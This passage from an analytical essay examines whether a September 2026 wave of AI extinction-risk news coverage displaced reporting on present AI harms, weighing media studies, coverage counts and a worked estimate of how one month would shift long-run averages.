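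When asked which AI story journalists were missing, Mollick chose what is happening inside companies, and said he was shocked at how rarely the perspectives of workers and managers come up. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a CARMA study of news from January to June 2026, offers some support for this. Executives made up about half or more of the commentators in AI coverage, and unions about 1%. These figures predate the September wave, so that month's extinction stories can't have caused the imbalance.

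### Coverage that others thought overdue

Four days before Coxon resigned, The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) complained that the media were ignoring AI's dangers. Its example was a Russian drone that attacked a petrol station in Ukraine and killed three civilians. Human operators had sent it there, but its onboard chip selected the final target, apparently propane tanks. The columnist wrote that the attack got "a few paragraphs in a few places" the same weekend that British media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans, by the columnist's "unscientific count".

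The column is about a threat to mankind, but its example is a present harm. Extinction stories had not crowded that harm out of the news, since the wave had not yet begun. If anything crowded it out, it was the weather, which fits the objection that AI stories also compete with the rest of the news.

After the resignation, the main argument for the coverage was who was speaking. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, earlier reporting had understated their fear, and the September coverage corrected that. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

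The comparison has a flaw, which Axios partly acknowledges. Aircraft engineers can estimate risks from tests and past accidents, whereas a researcher's 10% for extinction may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Lorenz's demand for specifics therefore still applies to the probability. It applies less to the news value, because a company's own safety researchers fearing its product would be a legitimate story even if they turned out to be wrong. Reporters may still not have examined the claim enough. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in The Irish Times, found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

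Impressions of how much coverage extinction got before September also conflict. In *Apocalypse Now?*, published on the Fox News site in October 2025, Kurtz (2025) asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI", after the *New York Times* ran an essay headed "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World". Five months later the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published its article on why everyone had stopped talking about the subject. Both may have been right about the weeks they had in mind, but only a count could show how much coverage there was.

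### No count reaches September

The most recent studies all stop too early, or measure something else.

| Count | Ends | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | September 2024 | The moral of each AI story, not the type of risk |
| Allaham and colleagues | October 2024 | Types of harm, including existential risk |
| GDELT television search | 10 June 2026 | Seconds of airtime with chosen words on screen |
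| GDELT governance dataset | June 2026 | Six broad frames, with extinction and other risks combined |
| Simon | June 2026 | Share of all news stories that mention AI |
| Sanchis | June 2026 | Eight types of risk, none of them extinction |

Piper and Pearman published their paper in October 2026, but the newest articles they studied were already two years old. The OECD's monitor covers September, but it counts events, not articles.

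Sanchis is the study closest in time to the September 2026 wave. It evaluated 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in 45 markets and reports which risks drove distrust of AI in the media.

| Risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Job losses and large-scale automation | 20% |
| Misinformation, deepfakes or election interference | 19% |
| Cybercrime, hacking or fraud | 18% |
| Loss of privacy or more surveillance | 15% |
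| AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight | 13% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% |
| Help with biological, chemical or other dangerous materials | 1% |

The shares add up to 99%, so they seem to divide a single total, unlike the multi-label shares in the 27-country study. The human oversight category is the closest to loss of control, but it could also include cases such as a benefits office letting software decide claims. Adding weapons and dangerous materials to it gives 22%, a generous upper limit for catastrophic risk in this list. The extinction coverage that critics complain about can hardly explain why bias gets only 5%, because jobs, misinformation and cybercrime took far more of the total.

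According to Sanchis, loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 before cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. Autonomous weapons rank lower in the percentages above, so this ranking must use another measure. The study also tracked 16 recurring narratives, including "AI as an existential threat", but the four most common were about productivity, guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and an arms race. Extinction therefore seems to have been a minor theme in the months just before the wave.

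CARMA, which advises companies on their reputations, doesn't explain in the study how it chose or classified its articles. It used an average of 12 articles per outlet over six months, though these outlets publish far more than two articles a month about AI. Its 2025 sample was also different, with 12,000 articles in 37 markets, so some of the apparent shift between risks could come from the change in sample.

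None of these figures can be carried forward to September. The 27-country corpus has an average of about 480 harm articles a month, and existential risk appears in 7.24% of the total. Suppose that researchers added a month like September 2026, with 1,000 harm articles, half of which mentioned extinction. The overall share would become

$$\frac{1{,}180 + 500}{16{,}312 + 1{,}000} \approx 9.7\%.$$

Even if half of a month's articles about AI harms mentioned extinction, the long-run average would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. An average that ends before September is therefore consistent with almost any level of coverage that month.

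The share of all news stories that mentioned extinction is just as uncertain. For *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets through Media Cloud. From January 2025 to June 2026, around 10% of their stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change. If 2.8% of AI stories mentioned extinction, as in the 27-country corpus, then about one in 360 of all news stories did. If a third of AI stories mentioned it during the peak, the figure would be one in 30, which is more than climate change normally gets. Repeating Simon's search for September, with "extinction" and similar words added, would narrow that range considerably.

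Television would be an even better place to look for crowding out. GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* describes a search of on-screen text that returns the total seconds of airtime for a given set of words. The trial covered CNN, Fox News and the channel formerly called MSNBC, but not the ABC and NBC newscasts, and it ended before September. The method still suits the question because a newscast has a fixed length, so a minute on extinction takes a minute from something else. The archive could show whether that time came from a story about AI in schools, the midterm elections or a storm. On-screen text is an imperfect guide, since a caption that reads "AI WARNING" could accompany a report on scams.

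Researchers who try this will have to account for schools reopening around September, which would probably increase stories about chatbots in classrooms in any year. A fair test would compare the change between August and September 2026 with the change between the same months in 2025. Researchers would also need to record what each item said about extinction, because a simple word count would add Trump's dismissal and Lennard's criticism to the coverage that critics call doomsaying.

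### Present harms in the same weeks

Stories about present harms kept appearing. Lennard's own article links to a *New York Times* report of 1 September on a ban on AI in New York City schools, and to a *Guardian* report on wastewater from data centres, published the day Coxon resigned. Fortune's explanation of why Coxon went viral, published two days later, is largely about data centres and electricity bills. In late October, Pramas (2026) argued in *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* that AI already harms large numbers of people and that news publishers must fight the technology companies to survive. Mollick's interview, which discussed jobs, followed a week later.

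These examples show only that coverage of present harms did not disappear completely, which nobody had claimed. Suppose news sites had been publishing 60 stories a day about AI in schools, and the wave of extinction coverage cut this to 30. Anyone who searched for such stories in September would still have found about 900, and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

Examples of neglected stories have the same weakness. Bode supports his list of missing stories with links to articles about several of them, including a *Guardian* report from July 2026 on technology companies abandoning their climate goals. The links show that journalists had covered those subjects, but almost all of the articles date from before September. They therefore do not establish whether extinction coverage displaced such reporting that month or the reporting continued and Bode linked to older articles.
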